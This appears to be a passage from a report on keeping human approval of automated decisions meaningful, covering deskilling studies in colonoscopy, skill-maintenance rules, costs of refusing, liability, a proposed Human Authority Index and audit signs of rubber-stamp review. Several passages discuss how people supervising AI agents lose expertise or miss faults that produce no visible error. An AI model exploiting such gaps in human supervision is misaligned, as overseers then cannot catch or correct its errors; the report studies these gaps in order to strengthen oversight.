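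Caseworkers who once searched the records themselves know what a seasonal worker's year looks like, but a recruit who has seen only the software's summaries may not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users of AI agents may likewise never acquire the expertise to supervise them. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they used the assistance passively.

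There is less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have, and the evidence is conflicting. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI assistance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients in the two periods differed, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

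A Norwegian trial then found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. That difference could easily be chance, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results during the AI period, so they may not have relied on it much. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence "nascent" and treats the rigorous measurement of lost skill as an open question. An agency therefore has no good reason to assume that its caseworkers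 will keep their skills, even though it isn't certain that they will lose them.

Employers may also let skills lapse on purpose. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays for both an automated checker and staff practice. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from skilled staff while the checker works, so it spends less on practice. In the simulation, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75 percent when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 percent. These figures come from assumptions rather than workplace data, but the model shows that sensible managers could end up with staff poorly prepared for a failure. Even hurried retraining takes time to help. If staff lose 10 percent of their skill each month and new training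 takes four months to have an effect, the organisation must start with about 37 percent more skill than the minimum.

Some regulators therefore require practice. A licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, as Gan and Gan report, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A benefits agency could ask each caseworker to work through one case a day from the original records and write down a conclusion before seeing the software's. If that took an hour, the office would lose 50 of its 300 daily reviews. That loss is large enough that an agency might agree to such a rule and then quietly drop it.

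### Refusing, waiting and paying for mistakes

A caseworker who has the right to refuse a suspension can still suffer for refusing it. If her manager counts the cases she clears and each refusal needs a ten-minute report, six refusals take an hour, in which she could have cleared five cases. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to punish staff for overriding their software, but most employers are under no such rule. An auditor should compare the ratings, pay and shifts of people who refuse often with those of people who seldom do. The auditor should also check whether refused suspensions were later approved, since a manager may have sent them to a more compliant colleague. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions, and a log of each override with the reasons for it. The log can protect caseworkers if managers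 use it to correct the software, but managers can also use it to single out those who refuse often.

People need time to judge whether to refuse an action, so nothing harmful should happen while they decide. A suspension can safely wait for approval, but a payment of arrears needs a deadline and a deputy who can approve it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but she recognized that some processes cannot simply stop. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be kept stable. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

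Gan and Gan point out that if a decision can safely wait until the checker works again, the organisation may need few or no people who can work without the checker. The benefits agency could stop issuing suspensions during a software failure and lose only money, but a hospital cannot postpone every diagnosis. An auditor can test the safe state by asking for a drill in which all the approvers are absent and nobody warns the software team.

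Whoever had the authority to prevent a harm should be liable for it. If the director sends each caseworker 200 flags a day, the agency should pay for the mistakes that haste produces. A supplier should pay for a fault in matching names that only the supplier could correct. A caseworker who ignored a hospital letter in the file, despite having the time, the evidence and the freedom to refuse, can fairly be disciplined. Gan and Gan's simulation suggests that the division of liability affects prevention as well as compensation. With the same checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors catches 50 percent of them when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm catches only 23 percent. But even an organisation that pays for every error may let its staff get out of practice, so the agency also needs a minimum standard.

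### The Human Authority Index

*Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) proposes a single score, the Human Authority Index, for many of these conditions. Peta Chirgwin, an Australian consultant, developed it from experience of heavily automated workplaces such as mines. The index began with three dimensions. Decision clarity is whether people know what they may decide and when to step in. Cognitive sustainability is whether they can meet the mental demands of the job and keep their skills. Psychosocial safety is whether they have real influence and can report problems without fear. An appendix adds a fourth dimension, work design, which is whether the organisation built the job to support human authority.

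The four dimensions are worth 25 points each, divided among 14 questions. Two questions carry the most points, at 10 each: whether operators could step in effectively now if the system failed, and whether the organisation has explicitly assigned to people the decisions that need human judgment. Another question, worth 8 points, is whether a person can override the system by a documented and tested route.

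Nobody has validated the index. Chirgwin calls it a conceptual model, derived from theory and practical experience, and lists testing its scores against safety outcomes as future work. Her example of a mining control room is invented, including the 34 percent rise in near-miss reports after a redesign. Because the points are added together, a system that nobody could override would lose only 8 points and could still score 92. An auditor would do better to treat the most important questions as pass or fail. None of the 14 questions covers whether the evidence comes from outside the system or who bears the consequences of a mistake.

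### Signs that approval is empty

Auditors often look first at how often people refuse. A refusal rate well below the measured error rate shows that reviewers are missing mistakes, but they can match the error rate without finding the mistakes. If 5 percent of the 2,000 flags are wrong, caseworkers who refused 100 at random would stop about 5 wrongful suspensions and 95 justified ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading a sample of cases as well as counting corrections. A count of corrections can also include changes that aren't refusals, such as when a caseworker rewrites a clumsy letter but still stops the payment. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, separates changes that keep the agent's decision from changes that replace it.

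Time per case is easier to measure. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the average reported for Cigna's doctors, so a very short time is strong evidence that no individual review took place. A long time proves much less, because a file can be open without anyone reading it. A short time may also be reasonable if someone has already judged the whole class of cases, as Cigna argued. What reviewers looked at may be more informative than how long they took. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, apparently with AI models as the reviewers, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they had looked up a line exposing it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer had never looked at such a line. A benefits agency could record whether caseworkers open the original bank statement, although caseworkers who know this is recorded may start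 opening it without reading it.

The agency tests caseworkers' attention directly by inserting invented cases with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. The British regulator suggests such "mystery shopping exercises" in its toolkit. The cases must concern fictitious people, or a missed error would stop a real household's money. The agency must also insert correct cases, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

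These results can mislead too. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* cites research in which planted mistakes made reviewers look better than they were. The samples can also be too small. With one planted error a day, a caseworker meets 20 in a working month, and if she catches 16, her true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The whole office would meet 200, which is enough to judge the office but not each person in it. Too many planted errors could also change how people work. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If caseworkers came to expect an error in every tenth file, they would read more suspiciously than usual.

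Asking the approvers how well they are doing is even less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed faults that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific problem. A low number of complaints from the public isn't reassuring either, since people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. Each month, the agency could instead contact 50 households whose payment suspensions a caseworker had approved, and use the households' own documents to determine whether each suspension was right.
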